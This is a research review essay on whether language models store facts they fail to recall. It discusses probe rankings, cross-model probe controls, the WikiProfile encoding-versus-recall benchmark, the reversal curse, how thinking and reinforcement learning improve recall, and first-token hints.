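The model was less likely to give "Volvo Buses" than any of the other four answers. In the second column it ties with "BMW Group", and a tie does not count as a success. The probe ranks it first but scores it only 0.465, so a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected it. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only that correct answers rank above incorrect ones.

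Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. The probe, which they trained on other questions, gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

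On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model may still be able to generate such an answer, since one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will be missing from 1,000 samples about 90% of the time. Accuracy was 21.2% for the model's default answer and 23.7% when the probe chose among the sampled answers. It reached 32.0% when the team added the missing right answers to the candidates.

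Ranking the right answer first is more impressive when there are more wrong answers. A random ranking would put it first 20% of the time with four wrong answers, but only 0.5% of the time with 200.

### How much of the knowledge is hidden

The best external score was always the probability of "True", so asking the model to check an answer revealed some of what it had failed to say. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that such checks recover most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge. On a task with exact labels, the difference between a model's scores for "YES" and "NO" achieved 0.887 to 0.980 at ranking valid answers above invalid ones, where 1 is perfect. A probe improved this by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion.

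The models' verdicts were less reliable than this ranking because the cut-off was in the wrong place. Adjusting the cut-off alone made the verdicts as reliable as the ranking. Suppose the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" is −1 for every valid answer and −4 for every invalid one. The model will always say "NO", although a cut-off of −2.5 would separate valid from invalid answers perfectly.

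*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also reports that, for answers generated by models, ten surface features of the answers matched or beat probes on new data. This could be a problem for *Inside-Out*, because the right answers that the team added came from a database and the wrong ones came from the model. However, the team trained the probe on right and wrong answers that the model had generated, so the probe could not have learned to tell the two sources apart.

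A probe trained on correctness may also pick up the model's own judgement of an answer, which usually agrees with the facts. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) compared right answers that a model confidently rejected with wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe for correctness should rank the right answers higher. Lu trained probes on maths questions and tested them on questions about films, and vice versa, in four models. In all eight tests, the probes ranked the wrong answers higher. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise. But if the probe in *Inside-Out* works similarly, the answer it ranks first is the one the model is most inclined to accept, which may be wrong.

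### Probes on another model's activations

If a probe reads something that one model has stored, a probe on a different model's activations should be worse at predicting the first model's answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes that predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. For each model, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the activations of other models reading the same questions.

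Probes on a model's own activations were not consistently better at predicting whether it would answer correctly than probes on another model's activations. This might be because any model's activations reveal whether a question is hard, for instance when its subject is obscure. On factual questions, two models were also both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that predicts whether Llama will succeed also predicts fairly well whether Gemma will.

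Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In their main comparison of three models, each model's own probe now did better on all three factual datasets, but not in maths. On the factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which fits the idea that the model retrieves a fact partway through its layers.

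The advantage is small. In a version of the test that included a larger model, Gemma-2-9B's own probe beat the best alternative on trivia questions by 0.034 in AUROC, closing 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. This implies that the other model's probe scored about 0.50 (chance) and Gemma's own about 0.53. Disputed questions are hard for any probe to predict, but an advantage this small is weak evidence of private knowledge. The evidence is also correlational, and Ashuach and colleagues suggest changing the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model's accuracy changes.

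Their result does not refute *Inside-Out*, because a question's difficulty can't help a probe rank the answers to that question. But it suggests a control that *Inside-Out* lacks, which is to train a probe on Llama's activations to rank Gemma's candidate answers. If that probe did as well as one trained on Gemma's own activations, the ranking would not be evidence of anything specific to Gemma, and much of the "hidden" knowledge might be general information about which answers are plausible.

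### Separating encoding from recall

Companies don't usually give outsiders access to the activations of their best models. WikiProfile, a benchmark from February 2026, tests storage by behaviour alone. Its developers used a language model to extract about 2,150 facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The benchmark tests each fact in several ways:

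| Test | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Encoding, completion | The article's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| Encoding, question | The same opening, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name |
| Direct recall | A question asking which bassist formed Love and Money, in two phrasings |
| Reverse recall | A question asking which band Paterson formed, in two phrasings |

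A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known only if the model passes all four recall questions. To pass a test, the model must usually be right across eight sampled answers.

The developers tested 13 models with and without thinking, which is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
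|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but failed to recall about 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 about 34%. The larger Gemma 3 models had encoded far more facts than the smaller ones, but they also had more encoded facts that they could not recall even with thinking (32% at 27 billion parameters, compared with 13% at 1 billion).

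Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed articles and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Earlier researchers had often attributed poor performance on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because passing one test of two is easier than passing four of four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. The share of facts it has encoded will be

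1 − 0.1² = 99%

and the share it knows will be

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

This produces a gap of 33 percentage points in a model that is equally good at every test. The real effect is smaller because results for the same fact are not independent, but it could also exaggerate the difference between rare and common facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when only the direct questions counted, and about 65% when the reverse questions counted too.

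A model may also pass the encoding tests for facts it never stored. The opening of the article gives the band's city, its year and the names of the other members, and a model might work out the missing name from these. The developers tried to choose facts with only one possible answer, but such an answer can still be guessable. One way to measure the problem would be to run the same tests on articles about events after the model's training, since the model would have to infer any fact it "encoded" there.

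### The reversal curse

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to answer "A" when asked what B is. Researchers call this the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model learned the link in only one direction. The WikiProfile paper instead proposes that the model stores the link in both directions but has trouble recalling it in one of them.

The evidence for this comes from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. When GPT-5 had to produce the answer itself, it recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. All but one of the 13 models recalled fewer of their encoded facts on reverse questions. When the models chose from four options, nine did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

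This shows that the models could use the fact to answer a reverse question, but not that they had stored a reverse link. Suppose a model has learned only that "Love and Money" leads to "Bobby Paterson". If asked which band Paterson formed, it can't retrieve the band from his name. But if "Love and Money" is among the options, it can use the forward link to retrieve Paterson from the band's name and check that he matches the question.

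Meng and colleagues' edits also worked in only one direction, from subject to answer. They propose that the subject's name is the key to a fact. If so, a question that contains only the answer lacks the key. The multiple-choice results are compatible with this account too.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking helped a great deal, even though WikiProfile's questions need no step-by-step reasoning. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. These models also became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of attempts. The developers considered whether thinking simply makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right, but that would not explain the greater consistency. In the Gemma 3 models, which had to be told to think step by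 step, consistency fell.

Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how this works. They first replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of short factual questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single copy of the sentence helped less. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, because it runs all its layers again for each one. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then shrank, and it never matched the benefit of real thinking.

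The content of the thinking accounts for most of the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model wrote while thinking, removed statements that linked the answer to the question, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. This restored most of the benefit of thinking. They call the effect factual priming and compare it to the way one memory can bring back another. However, the answer could still appear in the remaining statements, and the model may sometimes have picked it from there.

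Priming can also mislead. When the model's thinking contained an invented fact, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Models don't automatically think in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled more facts when prompted to think step by step, although they don't need this prompt for maths. Thinking also doesn't always make recall complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions for which sources document more than one account. The best open model with over a trillion parameters gave all the accounts 52% of the time, compared with an average of 5% for open models with fewer than 10 billion. Thinking substantially helped some of the strongest models, but not all of them.

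### Better recall without new facts

Further training can make recall worse while leaving other abilities intact. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on questions from one domain lowered its accuracy on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed stable or rose slightly. Those benchmarks cover other facts, so the comparison only suggests that the model still stored the trivia answers.

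If training can impair access to facts, it might also improve it. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model had to answer without thinking, and its only reward was for a correct answer. The team removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, rose sharply:

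| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning on correct answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 34.1% |

The relative gain averaged about 27% across the benchmarks. Since the training contained none of the tested facts, the models must have improved at using knowledge they already had. Fine-tuning on correct answers helped much less, even though it should also have taught the models which form of answer the grader accepts, so learning that form probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

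Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. Among questions that a model initially got wrong, the training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none. An answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from 128 samples about 28% of the time, so the models may already have been able to give some of these answers, though rarely.

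Yang and colleagues also compared how often the models gave at least one right answer in a fixed number of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the models did as well in one or two attempts as they had previously done in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, they did almost equally well before and after training. The team concludes that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely without adding facts.

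However, success within 256 attempts is poor evidence that a model had stored the fact. A model that guesses at random among 50 cities will name the right one at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of

1 − (49/50)²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

The improvement on the first attempt is more convincing, because better guessing of this kind would not raise it by 13 to 16 points.

The most useful training questions were those the model had not answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Repeated attempts during training occasionally produced a right answer, which the reward reinforced. Reinforcement learning did not help on SimpleQA, a much harder benchmark on which the models started at about 4–5% accuracy. The models may have lacked the facts it tests, or produced them too rarely for the reward to have any effect.

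### Supplying the first token

A much smaller hint than the opening of an article can also fix many errors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters and excluded single-token answers. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy.

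Many answers seem to go wrong at the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty was highest at this token, where it predicted correctness almost as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer did. One-token hints also fixed more of this model's errors than all longer hints combined.

But the hint contains information. Suppose a model has not stored which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and gives London 40%, Athens 25%, Rome 20% and Paris 15%. If the prompt adds that the answer starts with "P", the model can infer the answer from its stored list of plausible cities and will output "Paris", because no other city on the list fits.

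To address this objection, Sok and colleagues first checked whether the models could reach the same answers without a hint. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62% and 47%. Hints and repeated reasoning therefore tend to recover the same facts, though some facts may be easier to guess by any method.

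Their second test is better. They chose questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely choices, and paired questions with the same type of answer. They tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's, and compared tokens that the model had considered about equally likely. If a hint only narrows down the options, then on a question whose answer is Paris, the model should continue "L" to "London" as confidently as "P" to "Paris". Each token serves once as the right start and once as the wrong one, which rules out that some tokens are just easier to continue.

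The four models tested continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. This is strong evidence that the hint does more than supply information, but it leaves room for a lot of inference. If a model recognised the right start in a share s of cases and was equally likely to favour either start in the others, the result would be

s + (1 − s)/2

which gives 60% for s = 0.2 and 67% for s = 0.34. Recognition in a fifth to a third of these cases would be enough to produce the whole effect.

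The models themselves could make little use of this recognition. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the one that led to the most confident answer. One of these attempts was right for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy hardly improved, because the model was usually less confident when continuing from the right start than from the wrong one it had already preferred. It was still more confident continuing from the right start than from most others.

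### Could the weights show which facts a model will recall?

*Inside-Out* infers storage from a probe's ranking, and *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, also uses a linear probe to measure what the model has retained. WikiProfile infers storage from completed text, and Sok and colleagues infer it from the effect of a hint. None of these studies finds a fact in the weights and uses that to predict whether the model will recall it.

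These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained on a single biography per person could complete the texts, so it would pass WikiProfile's encoding test, but a probe on a person's name found little information about that person. The model's wrong answers would count as recall failures under WikiProfile, even though the model lacked the link from name to facts that the questions required. An apparent recall failure can therefore be a fault in how the model stored the fact.

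Researchers could use Meng and colleagues' formula to test for such a link directly. They could use WikiProfile's questions to sort the facts in an open model such as Gemma 3 27B, then compute the values that the MLPs produce at the end of each subject's name and measure how strongly those values favour the right answer. If the values favoured it as strongly for facts that the model had encoded but could not recall as for facts it could recall, the problem would lie in later steps, such as the attention heads that copy the property to the end of the prompt. If they did not, the model would lack a usable link from the name. Either result would let researchers predict which questions the model will get wrong before asking them.
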